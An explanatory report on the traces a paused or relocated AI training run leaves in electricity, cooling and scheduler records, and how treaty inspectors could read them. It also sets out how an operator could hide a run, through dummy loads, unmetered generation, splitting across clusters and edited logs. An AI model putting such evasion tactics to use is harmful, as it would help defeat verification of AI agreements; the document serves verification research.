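# Forensic traces that a paused or relocated AI training run leaves in a data center

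## What does a training run do in a data center, and what changes when it stops or moves?

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs) work on it together for weeks or months. During that time, the data center's systems record its operation in meter readings, water temperatures, lists of jobs and counts of network traffic. If the operator (the company or state body that runs the data center) stops the run or continues it elsewhere, the records that remain are the run's forensic traces. An inspector (the outside party that examines the site) might use them to establish that the run took place.

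The question comes from proposals for international agreements that would cap or forbid large training runs. An operator warned of an inspection could save the state of an undeclared run, stop it, and show the inspectors a hall of chips that are idle or serving customers. It could also resume the run at a second site that nobody plans to inspect. Researchers have written a good deal about instruments that would detect a run in progress, but little about what ordinary equipment would still hold a month after the run stopped. Any answer therefore has to rely on knowledge of how that equipment works and on inference, as well as on measurement.

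### The training step

A model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them by repeating one step up to millions of times. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, they work backward through the same calculation to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Different groups of accelerators process different examples, so they exchange their gradients and average them. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into corrections, then updates every parameter, and the next step starts from the new values.

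The averaging keeps the chips in lockstep, because no group can go far ahead until the others have sent their gradients. Every step waits for the slowest GPU (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), so one weak component slows the whole run. Overheating chips and congested links can cut throughput by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Each iteration has a compute phase that draws a lot of power and a communication phase that draws less, and the two alternate about once a second. This regular rise and fall in power is called the iteration cadence, and it may or may not survive in a stored power record.

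Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. The parameters stay fixed, so the chips don't exchange gradients or run an optimizer, and a site can split them into many small, independent groups. Serving software adds and drops requests at every step, which is why Kimpson and colleagues model inference power as having no steady rhythm. Still, training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard telling them apart at the chip level as a difficult problem. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear because the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so a good part of the training is itself inference.

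### The example run

The example run is a hypothetical training run used here to show how large the traces would be. It uses Nvidia's H100 accelerator because the specifications are public. An operator today would more likely use newer chips, and fewer of them.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 10^26 operations | assumption |
| Accelerators | 50,000 H100s | assumption |
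| Peak speed per chip | 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations a second) | Nvidia's specification, 16-bit arithmetic |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | assumption |
| Duration | about 58.5 days | arithmetic |
| Chip time | about 70 million chip-hours | arithmetic |
| Power per chip, with cooling | 1.4 kW | assumption |
| Load of the run | 70 MW | arithmetic |
| Energy | about 98 GWh | arithmetic |
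| Model size | one trillion parameters | assumption |
| Checkpoint | 14 TB, at 14 bytes per parameter | assumption and arithmetic |

The duration is 10^26 divided by the useful speed of all the chips together (50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4), or about 5.06 million seconds. At one iteration a second, that is roughly five million iterations. Of the 14 bytes per parameter, two store the parameter in 16-bit form and twelve store a more precise copy and the two running averages that a common optimizer keeps. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding this state takes 175 of them. Serving the finished model requires only two bytes per parameter, so 25 chips could hold it.

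Two of the assumptions are questionable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that training commonly achieves around 50% of peak, which would shorten the run to about 47 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip, which would lower the load to 50 MW. Neither change would keep the data center hidden. On Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of the evidence, satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW, so other governments would know that a building of this size exists, but not how the operator had been using it.

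### The building and the records it keeps

Electricity arrives at high voltage through a substation, where the utility has its meter. Transformers lower the voltage, distribution units feed the racks, and batteries and generators provide backup power during outages. The utility needs its meter readings for billing, so unless the site generates its own power, another company has at least one record of its consumption. The operator usually has finer-grained meters closer to the racks. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which air or water carries to chillers or cooling towers. The cooling control system has to measure temperatures, flows and pump speeds to regulate them, and it commonly stores those measurements.

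A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, some local drives and a small management controller that keeps running even when the server is off. The controller logs faults and sensor readings. The accelerators report telemetry, which consists of automatic measurements of their state and activity, such as temperature, power and errors, but they do not necessarily retain a long history of it.

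The data center has two networks. One joins the accelerators to each other and carries the gradients. Its switches count the bytes that pass but keep no copy of them. The other connects the servers to storage, to the operator's staff and to the outside world, and its routers and firewalls often log individual connections. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat the two differently because the accelerators exchange so much data that logging all of it seems infeasible, whereas logging the traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of accelerators, or of the whole site, is more manageable.

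Storage holds the training data, the code and the saved states of the model, and the file system automatically records timestamps for each file. The management software includes a scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs and needs a table of jobs, owners and start times to do so. Most large sites also keep an accounting database of finished jobs and run a monitoring system that collects telemetry from every server.

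Data centers keep these records even when nobody expects an inspection, because they need them for billing, cooling and job scheduling. But by default, no equipment keeps a full copy of the program that the accelerators ran or the data they exchanged, which are the two things an inspector would most want to see.

### A pause and a relocation as events

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters and optimizer state from which training can resume. Operators save checkpoints throughout a run because without them, a hardware failure would erase all the work so far. A paused run is one the operator stopped after saving a checkpoint and intends to resume.

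The pause begins with that last checkpoint. The accelerators send their shares of the state over the network to storage, which adds 14 TB of newly timestamped files. The scheduler then ends the job and records the end time. Idle accelerators draw far less power than busy ones, so for the example run the substation meter would register a drop of tens of megawatts. The load on the cooling system would fall somewhat later, because the water takes time to lose its heat.

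The traces a stopped run leaves depend largely on what the chips do next. If they sit idle, the electricity records show a long period of low power use that an inspector could spot without knowing anything about AI. If the operator switches them to inference, power use recovers at least partly, and the scheduler's records show new jobs under new owners. For the inference service to be convincing, requests must also arrive over the outside network, and an operator without customers would have to fake them.

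Each of these traces can have an innocent cause. Large runs stop whenever important hardware fails, and declared runs eventually end. A burst of data writes followed by a fall in load is good evidence that a big job ended, but it doesn't reliably show what the job was.

The operator can lose the logs without harming the project, but can't resume a paused run without the checkpoint. The checkpoint is 14 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive, so it may be stored in a desk drawer in another building.

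To relocate a run, the operator resumes it at another site from a saved checkpoint. The first site goes through the same events as in a pause, but the checkpoint also leaves, either over the outside network or on a storage device that someone carries out. The operator also has to move the code and any training data the second site lacks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). By that rule, the example run processes about 17 trillion tokens, or nearly 70 TB at four bytes each, so the data can easily be larger than the checkpoint.

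At the second site, the traces appear in the opposite order: large files arrive, an unusually large job starts, and the load climbs. The cadence may differ from the old one. Kimpson and colleagues note that it varies with batch size, the division of work among chips, the interconnect and the hardware, and a move may change all of these. The run may also be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that anyone cheating on a ban would spread training over many small or medium clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. If the operator of the example run stopped it halfway, ten such clusters could finish it in another 29 days, provided that the distance between them did not reduce efficiency. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distance will reduce it very little.

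### What inspectors would look at

Most verification proposals include visits by inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors comparing chip identifiers with the declared inventory, checking the site's total computing power against a limit, looking for tampering, examining records and transcripts of large training runs, and reading the chips' activity logs. Inspectors could visit periodically, stay permanently, or come at short notice on suspicion, as the chemical weapons treaty allows.

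Of the items on that list, only the logs and the training records can show past activity. Wasil and colleagues say in a note that for inspections to reveal unauthorized training, an agreement would probably have to require chips that keep activity logs. They also name "doctoring logs" as a way to defeat an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an on-site inspection as going to the chips and checking by eye which ones are there. An inspector who counts 50,000 H100s this way learns the site's capacity, but not what it was used for last month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, with the reservation that they "cannot provide continuous monitoring".

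Scher and Thiergart try to close this gap with what they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspector confirms parts of it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. This comparison of available and explained chip-hours is a compute balance. Over 90 days, the 50,000 chips of the example run could supply 108 million chip-hours, and the run would use 65% of them, too large a share to be mistaken for a rounding error. The difficulty is that the operator writes the registry. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to keep a database of the GPU-hours of every workload. The companies would write that record themselves too, although Dean and Larsen also propose auditing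 measures.

Paused and relocated runs illustrate two problems that Baker and colleagues distinguish: undeclared use of a data center that inspectors know about, and a data center that they do not know about. Relocating a run can turn the first problem into the second. To address both, they propose six largely independent layers of verification, namely security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Inspectors would read the sensors' logs on site while the facility's owner watches, as in nuclear inspections. The sensors have to be installed first, though, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The layers that rely on people are the ones that could provide evidence from before any agreement, because an engineer can remember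 a run that no trusted device recorded.

Verification here can mean either live monitoring or reconstruction. Live monitoring means measuring the work as it happens, with instruments that the inspector trusts. Reconstruction means working out afterwards what happened, from whatever records exist. Some schemes combine the two by collecting records during the work so that it can be checked later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that accelerators occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, so that inspectors could later find a violating run from "the past few months". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector timestamp all traffic in and out of a data center and hash it into short codes, which the operator could later use to prove its declared work.

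Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include short-notice inspections. Their table separates checks on chip activity, which catch forbidden work as it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations afterward. An undeclared run that has already stopped doesn't fit well in either category.

The first inspectors to check a training pause may have to work in data centers where nobody has installed a trusted instrument. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the technical tools for live monitoring are not ready to deploy. If states agreed on a pause now, they would therefore probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. For anything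 that happened before they arrived, the inspectors would have to rely on the staff's word and the data centers' ordinary records.

### Four questions for every trace

The value of such a record as evidence depends first on who writes it. A utility's meter and an operator's scheduler might both show heavy use from March to May, but the operator's administrators can rewrite the scheduler's database and have no such access to the utility's.

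Utilities often store electricity use as interval data, with one average or total per fixed period. A 15-minute average covers about 900 iterations of the example run, so it hides the cadence of individual iterations but preserves the total energy.

Every routine record has a retention period, after which the system deletes or overwrites it. If a site keeps job logs for 30 days and an inspector arrives on day 90, the logs are gone even if nobody tried to destroy evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after AI incidents, ranks evidence by how quickly it decays. In its ranking, model weights, checkpoints and training data are among the most stable, and they usually remain with the provider. In a hidden run, they would remain with the operator, who has the strongest reason to move them.

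Finally, other parties may hold records of the same activity. A clean-up is the deliberate deletion, alteration or replacement of records and equipment to hide past activity. An operator can clean up what it controls, but this does not automatically change the utility's billing system, the network carrier's traffic records or a maintenance contractor's files. If the operator edits its own records and forgets the matching outside ones, an inspector can ask about the discrepancy.

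## How much computation can electricity and cooling records account for?

Every operation on an accelerator uses some energy, so an inspector can use a year of the utility's meter readings to tell whether a site was busy and to put an upper limit on how much it could have computed. The readings give only a rough estimate of how many operations it actually performed.

### The records and who holds them

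Texas is a convenient example because it publishes its metering rules in detail. Under the *Nodal Protocols* (2025) of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, the utility installs, controls and maintains the meters used for billing, and only utilities may submit those readings to ERCOT. Some customers can choose a meter owned by a third company, but the data still goes through the utility. According to ERCOT's *2025 TDSP AMS Data Practices Matrix* (2025), five utilities deliver 96 values a day for each smart meter, one for every 15 minutes, with no gaps allowed. They send the same files to ERCOT and to a shared portal for retailers and customers. A site drawing 70 MW would have a heavier installation than an ordinary smart meter, and the protocols set separate interval-recording requirements for that class.

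An operator would need help from several organizations to erase the record of its electricity use. The Texas Administrative Code obliges electricity retailers to keep required records, presumably including billing data, for at least two years.

A billing meter gives one number for the whole site. According to *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, a brief from the US policy group ARI, utilities can track a facility's total load but can't tell how much goes to computing and how much to cooling. The United States has no standard reporting that would provide this breakdown.

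Some grid connections have much finer recorders, and more are likely to get them, because data centers sometimes disconnect from the grid all at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has been analyzing such events since 2022 and issued an alert about them in May (NERC, 2026). A draft of the alert, in the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), calls for transmission companies to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance triggers them. Sampling rates and retention periods would differ between facilities, and there is no penalty for ignoring the alert.

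New binding rules may require large computing sites to record electrical disturbances. In July, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts, which apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW with a grid connection of at least 100 kV. These sites would need time-synchronized recorders for breaker operations, faults and slower disturbances, and the recorders' owners would have to supply the data on request. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

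These recorders would be of limited use to an inspector despite their high sampling rates. NERC's *PRC-002-3 — Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements*, an older standard for grid equipment, requires fault recorders to take at least 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second on a 60 Hz grid, but the mandatory recording covers only a few cycles around the fault. The continuous low-resolution record would be more relevant, but it may not have been kept. Under the August drafts, whoever owns the main transformer must record disturbances, and at a large campus that may be the operator.

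Documents from the grid connection process could matter as much as the recordings. NERC's alert tells grid planners to ask each site how fast its load can ramp up and down and what the facility is for, listing AI training as one possible use. It also recommends testing the whole facility at full load and at no load, where possible, with the computing equipment installed. A utility that followed this advice would have reference levels for the building's load and the operator's own statement of its purpose, both from before anyone had a reason to mislead an inspector.

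The operator keeps nearly all the records made on site. The table's entries for the billing meter and the disturbance recorder come from published rules or drafts. The others describe common practice, which varies a good deal.

| Record | Who keeps it | Resolution | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | utility, grid operator, retailer | 15 minutes (Texas) | probably two years or more (Texas) |
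| Disturbance recorder at the grid connection | utility or operator | continuous at low resolution, very fine during faults | varies by facility |
| Generator and battery logs | operator; fuel suppliers keep delivery records | seconds to hours | operator's choice |
| Rack and busbar meters (a busbar is a shared power rail feeding a row of racks) | operator | seconds to minutes | operator's choice |
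| Building-management log of coolant flow, temperatures, pumps and chillers | operator, sometimes a maintenance contractor | one to 15 minutes | operator's choice, often limited by disk space |
| Water meter | water company | hourly to monthly | as long as billing requires |

### A pause in 15-minute data

At 70 MW, the example run would produce about 5,600 consecutive quarter-hour readings near 17.5 MWh each. If an idle H100 draws 0.3 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling, the hall idles at 15 MW. After the pause, the readings would drop to about 3.75 MWh and stay there.

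The 15-minute reading that spans the stop can be used to estimate when within that interval the job ended. If power falls from 70 MW to 15 MW five minutes into the interval, the average is (5 × 70 + 10 × 15) / 15, or about 33 MW. An inspector who knows the power levels before and after the stop can use that average to calculate when the job ended. The cooling plant's slower decline makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but the inspector could still compare it with when the operator learned of the inspection.

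The record is this clear only if the chips stay idle. If the operator runs an inference service on them, the load might settle near 50 MW, and the record would show only a change of level, which has many ordinary explanations. The operator could also hold the site at 70 MW with a dummy load, a program that multiplies random numbers and discards the results. Compared with idling, this would use an extra 55 MW × 24 hours, or 1,320 MWh a day. At an assumed $60 per MWh, that costs about $80,000 a day, which the owner of 50,000 H100s can afford.

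A dummy load hides when a training run stopped, but it can't lower any reading that the utility already has. After a month, it would also add 40 GWh to the total that the operator has to explain. Unless the operator has invented customers, it would have no computing work to account for that energy.

An operator has a better chance of deceiving the utility by keeping the energy off its meter. A site's actual consumption is its grid imports, on-site generation and battery discharge, minus battery charging and exports. On July 22, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, according to PJM (2026), the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States. The grid lost their load, but such transfers are meant to keep the computers running. A drop in the utility's meter readings is therefore poor evidence of a pause until the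 inspector has ruled out on-site power.

Outsiders can detect on-site power generation, though, when it runs for weeks. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh per liter, so supplying the example run's 98 GWh would take about 24 million liters, or about 800 tanker loads. Gas arrives by pipeline through a supplier's meter. Turbines are also easy to spot. According to ARI, xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus data center in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection, and civil society groups revealed this by commissioning flyovers. Batteries can shift energy by minutes or hours but barely change a monthly total.

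An inspector looking for a relocated run would want the utility records of both sites. A 55 MW drop at one site and a similar rise at the other a few days later would suggest that the run had moved, but would be far from conclusive where new data centers open often. If the operator splits the run among ten clusters of 5,000 chips, each draws only 7 MW. That is well below the 50 MW threshold in the draft standards, and a utility has many other customers that draw about as much.

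### Heat as a second measurement of the same energy

In a liquid-cooled hall, most of the servers' heat leaves in the coolant. An inspector can calculate it from the logged flow and the temperatures on the way in and out:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat removed per second, m is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the heat capacity of water (4.186 kJ per kilogram per degree Celsius), and ΔT is the water's temperature rise. Suppose the log for the example run shows 1,400 kilograms of water flowing per second, entering at 20°C and leaving at 30°C. Then Q is 1,400 × 4.186 × 10 = 58,604 kW, or about 58.6 MW.

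Over 58.5 days, this adds up to 82 GWh, against 98 GWh at the utility's meter. The 16 GWh difference averages 11 MW, a plausible amount for chillers, pumps and electrical losses. Comparing the two totals therefore gives the split between computing and cooling, which the utility doesn't have. Its accuracy depends on the sensors. If both thermometers are off by 0.2°C in opposite directions, the temperature rise and the heat calculated from it are both off by 4%.

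The heat record lags behind the electricity record. If the loop holds 1,000 cubic meters of water, the water takes about 12 minutes to circulate at this flow, so the return temperature falls gradually over the interval or two after the chips stop. Some sites also have large tanks of chilled water. A 10,000-cubic-meter tank that warms by 10°C absorbs about 116 MWh, or two hours of this hall's heat. That could make it harder to tell when the chips stopped, but it isn't enough to hide weeks of operation.

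Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, so the water company's bills provide another outside record of the heat they remove. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 MJ, so removing 58.6 MW entirely by evaporation would consume about 24 kilograms a second, or 2,000 cubic meters a day. The bills are less useful in cold weather, when the towers evaporate less, and at sites with dry coolers, which use hardly any water.

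The cooling log is weaker evidence than the utility's readings because the operator controls the building-management system. It is still useful because many of its quantities have to agree. An operator who lowers a hall's recorded power also has to lower the recorded flow or temperature rise, adjust the pump speeds and chiller loads to match, and keep all of these values consistent with each day's outdoor weather. A forger could probably do this with care and a simulation, but probably not by editing a few columns in a hurry.

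Cooling records can expose a dummy load that doesn't heat the coolant. For example, a bank of electric heaters in the yard would raise the electricity bill without warming the coolant. But if the accelerators run meaningless arithmetic, the electricity and cooling records both look exactly as they would during real work.

### Why the same energy can mean different amounts of computation

The example run uses 98 GWh for 10^26 operations, or 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation with everything included. The energy per operation depends on choices that the operator makes, so the inspector can't calculate the number of operations simply by dividing the total energy by a fixed figure.

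Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much this freedom is worth to an operator who wants to hide computation. Their other paper is about recognizing training from its power signature, whereas this one is only about the amount of computation. They write the power at any moment as

P = r × F + P0

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one costs, and P0 is overhead such as idle draw and cooling. The meter gives P alone. If a chip draws 300 W above its overhead, it could be doing 150 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each or 300 trillion at 1 picojoule. Both produce the same reading, so the calculation has no single answer, and the best an inspector can get is a range.

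Four factors affect r. An operation on 8-bit numbers switches fewer transistors than one on 32-bit numbers. The values also matter, because multiplying by zero switches very few transistors. Fetching data from farther away uses more energy, and so does running the chip at a higher voltage. An outside meter can't measure any of these factors directly.

In their model, the operator declares some amount of work and may secretly do more. The inspector assumes that the power readings are genuine and that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the inspector would have to check it another way, such as by repeating the work.

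The energy budget follows from what an honest operator might have used. Let C_dec be the declared number of operations. At its most expensive, the declared work could have cost r_high per operation, with the overhead also at its highest, so the inspector can't object to any total up to that level. A cheating operator does the declared work at the lowest possible cost, r_low, keeps the overhead low, and spends the savings on hidden operations at their lowest cost, r_hid. The hidden work is then at most

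C_hid = [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE0] / r_hid

where ΔE0 is the uncertainty in the overhead energy. More declared work means more room for false savings, and so more cover.

The capacity limit, by contrast, falls as declared work increases, because hidden work can use only the chip time that declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's peak capacity, the hidden work can use at most (1 − h) × γ of that capacity, where γ is the ratio of the chip's speed in the hidden work's number format to its speed in the declared work's format. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-center GPU, γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers.

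Their bound β is the smaller of these two limits, both expressed as fractions of the chip's full capacity over the period. β peaks when the chip is partly occupied, because an idle chip gives little cover for undeclared work and a fully occupied one has no time for it. Since the operator chooses how much work to declare, the inspector has to assume the peak value.

### The measurements on the A100

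Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. Number format accounted for most of this range, a factor of 13.5, while data values accounted for a factor of 1.88 and data location for only 4%. With the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

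They then measured the chip with no declared work running. It drew as little as 62.9 W when cold and as much as 96.2 W just after heavy work. With an allowance for measurement error, this left 41.2 W of uncertainty in the overhead. Lastly, they added increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed ten-second window and measured the rise in energy use. Each additional 8-bit operation on zeros used about 0.53 picojoules, and they adopted the lower confidence limit of 0.51.

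With these values, the energy limit is 2.14 × h + 0.26. The 2.14 is the spread in energy use (2.19 − 1.10) divided by 0.51, and the 0.26 comes from the overhead. The capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits cross at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16.

In the worst case, an inspector can't use the meter readings to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at 16 bits over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. It already assumes that the inspector has checked the number format of the declared work. The figure is pessimistic because it sets the energy figures for the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead to the values that most favor a cheat, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve all three at once.

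An experiment tested how much of this room an actual cheat could use. An honest run performed a set number of 16-bit operations on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle until ten seconds had passed. A cheating run performed the same number on data that takes less energy and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until its energy use nearly matched. In one pairing, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules. The largest load that passed the inspector's test was 41% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, so the worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times that capacity.

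An inspector with more information than the meter readings can make a better estimate of the computation. In this table, the conditions in each row are in addition to those in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Bound β |
|---|---|
| Energy total, and that the declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The real cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
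| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed, which also reveals the voltage. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready to deploy. The drop to 0.071 comes from excluding useless arithmetic. The hidden operations that use the least energy are multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing, while the language-model blocks they measured used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Excluding useless arithmetic is reasonable if the cheat wants a trained model, but they don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy. They also looked separately at hidden work in 16-bit format, which they consider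 more realistic for training a frontier model. With only the meter and the declared format, restricting hidden work to 16-bit lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

At peak speed, the example run's 50,000 H100s could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 58.5 days, so the run uses 40% of their capacity. If the A100 figures carried over, the 41% that the team hid would be just enough to cover the whole run, and 5.9% would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This comparison makes hiding the run look easier than it would be. A real training run that achieves 40% of peak occupies its chips the entire time, because they spend much of it waiting for data and for each other, so it would leave little room for the declared work.

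It is also unclear whether the figures carry over. The team measured single A100s using the chip's own energy counter rather than a meter on the power feed, and couldn't control the clock speed. They give no bound for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread work across thousands of chips. A facility meter also includes cooling and conversion losses, which add to the uncertain overhead. Rack meters and the heat balance could reduce that uncertainty if the inspector had reason to trust them.

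The bound uses only the total energy over the period, so for an inspector who arrives late, old 15-minute readings work as well as a much finer trace. The method also requires that the declared work really ran, which is harder to establish afterward. If an operator falsely says that its chips spent April and May serving customers, all the energy assigned to those customers was available for training. Until the inspector can confirm the claim, the readings are compatible with any amount of training up to the capacity of the chips.

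### An estimator that assumes training

A separate experiment on two Nvidia V100s, a still older GPU, had a much more encouraging result. The experimenter tried to estimate how many operations a training job had performed from readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the two GPUs. The test jobs were small language-model training loops in 88 configurations, all of which kept the GPUs at least 80% busy. The experimenter repeatedly fitted the estimator to two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest.

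A linear formula using power, memory and traffic readings had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network using all three readings reduced it to 10.4%. The power-only result is the most relevant for past runs, because a site is more likely to have kept power readings than a history of memory activity. However, these readings came from the GPU boards, and a utility's total for a whole building is a much cruder input.

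The experimenter then tried to fool the estimator without tampering with the readings or using more than twice the GPU time. Unusually large batches of training examples made the estimates less accurate, but capping the GPUs' power made no difference. The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst single case the estimated number of operations was 41% too low. Three six-second pauses made the monitoring program count one job as four. The pauses wouldn't mislead an inspector adding up months of energy, since the total doesn't depend on where one job ends and another begins.

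An error of 10% is consistent with a β of 1.16 because the estimator relies on knowing that the GPUs were training, in 16-bit format, at high utilization, so the energy per operation can't vary much. The bound allows the operator to do anything the chip can physically do. An inspector who already had good evidence of a training run could use this kind of estimator to judge its size, perhaps to within a factor of two. The inspector would need that evidence first, because the estimator would give an equally precise figure for a month of inference.

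### What an energy total proves

Energy records provide their strongest evidence against a claim that the chips were idle. In the example, a hall drawing 70 MW uses 55 MW more than an idle one. Over 58.5 days, that adds up to 77 GWh, far more than any plausible billing meter error. The operator would have to explain what used the energy, and the inspector could then check that explanation.

The records can also show that a site used too little electricity for a given training run. Suppose a data center used 7.2 GWh in the month under suspicion, an average of 10 MW. At the example's 1.4 kW per chip, this would power about 7,100 H100s, which could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at peak speed. Even if they used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the maximum would be below 4 × 10^25. The site couldn't have carried out the whole example run in that month, although it could have contributed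 a share. An inspector who relies on this argument needs to know which chips were there, because newer ones do more work per joule, and must be sure that no generator was supplying unmetered power.

Energy totals don't set a useful minimum on how much training took place. The 98 GWh of the example run allows up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit format, but it is equally consistent with no training. A busy inference service, a scientific simulation or a dummy load could each have used as much electricity.

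## Can a stored power trace show that the work was training?

A detailed recording of how the power rose and fell might distinguish a month of training from a month of inference, which an energy total can't do. The evidence would be the iteration cadence, the rhythm in the power draw as training steps repeat. Software detects this rhythm very reliably in simulations, and researchers experimenting on single GPUs have recognized training from finer details of the current. But an inspector who arrives after the run has stopped needs somebody to have kept a recording that was sampled fast enough, which ordinary meters don't produce.

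### Why training has a rhythm and inference doesn't

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A load that rises and falls regularly once a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). An irregular load spreads its fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a statistical model of training power to study its effects on the grid. In their model, the compute phase fills 55–80% of each iteration, power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. This cycle produces a strong spectral line because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. The combined swing of 50,000 synchronized chips is 50,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuated independently,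 most of the fluctuations would cancel, and the combined swing would be only about 224 times that of one chip, the square root of 50,000.

Inference servers mostly do fluctuate independently, and new prompts arrive at random moments, so their power has no lasting period.

The training line has some width, and its frequency drifts. In the model, iterations vary in length by about 10%, which gives a line at 1 Hz a width of roughly 0.06 Hz. When overheating chips or congested links slow the run, the whole line moves to a lower frequency. Daily temperature changes alter the run's speed by another 1–2%. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency can therefore miss a run whose iteration rate drifts.

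Some runs also iterate more slowly than Ko and Zhu's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration periods of one to ten seconds, which is a frequency of 0.1 to 1 Hz.

### Following a line that moves

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility in which one dominant job has 90% of the AI load, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The dominant job is either training or inference. They generated 200 five-minute traces of each kind, as a meter taking 20 readings a second would record them, and looked for the line with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy:

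1. Cut the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and compute the spectrum of each. This gives 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Divide the power in each bin by the median for that frame, and take the logarithm. The result, the bin's contrast, measures how far it stands out from the others at that moment. Slow changes in the total load drop out.
3. Consider paths that pass through one bin in each frame. A path gains the contrast of every bin it visits and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
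4. Find the path with the highest score. The Viterbi algorithm does this without trying all 23^36 paths, because at each frame it keeps only the best path leading to each bin.
5. Divide the score by the number of frames and compare it with a threshold, which the team set so that 1% of the inference traces exceed it.

As a formula, the score is

V = (total contrast − total bins moved) / 36

A training line that wanders still scores high because the path can bend to follow it. A power trace from inference also has a best path, but that path only connects random fluctuations. In one example it scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

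The tracker detected every training trace when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, the most tested. A simpler test for a fixed peak detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% when the cadence wandered by 0.4 Hz.

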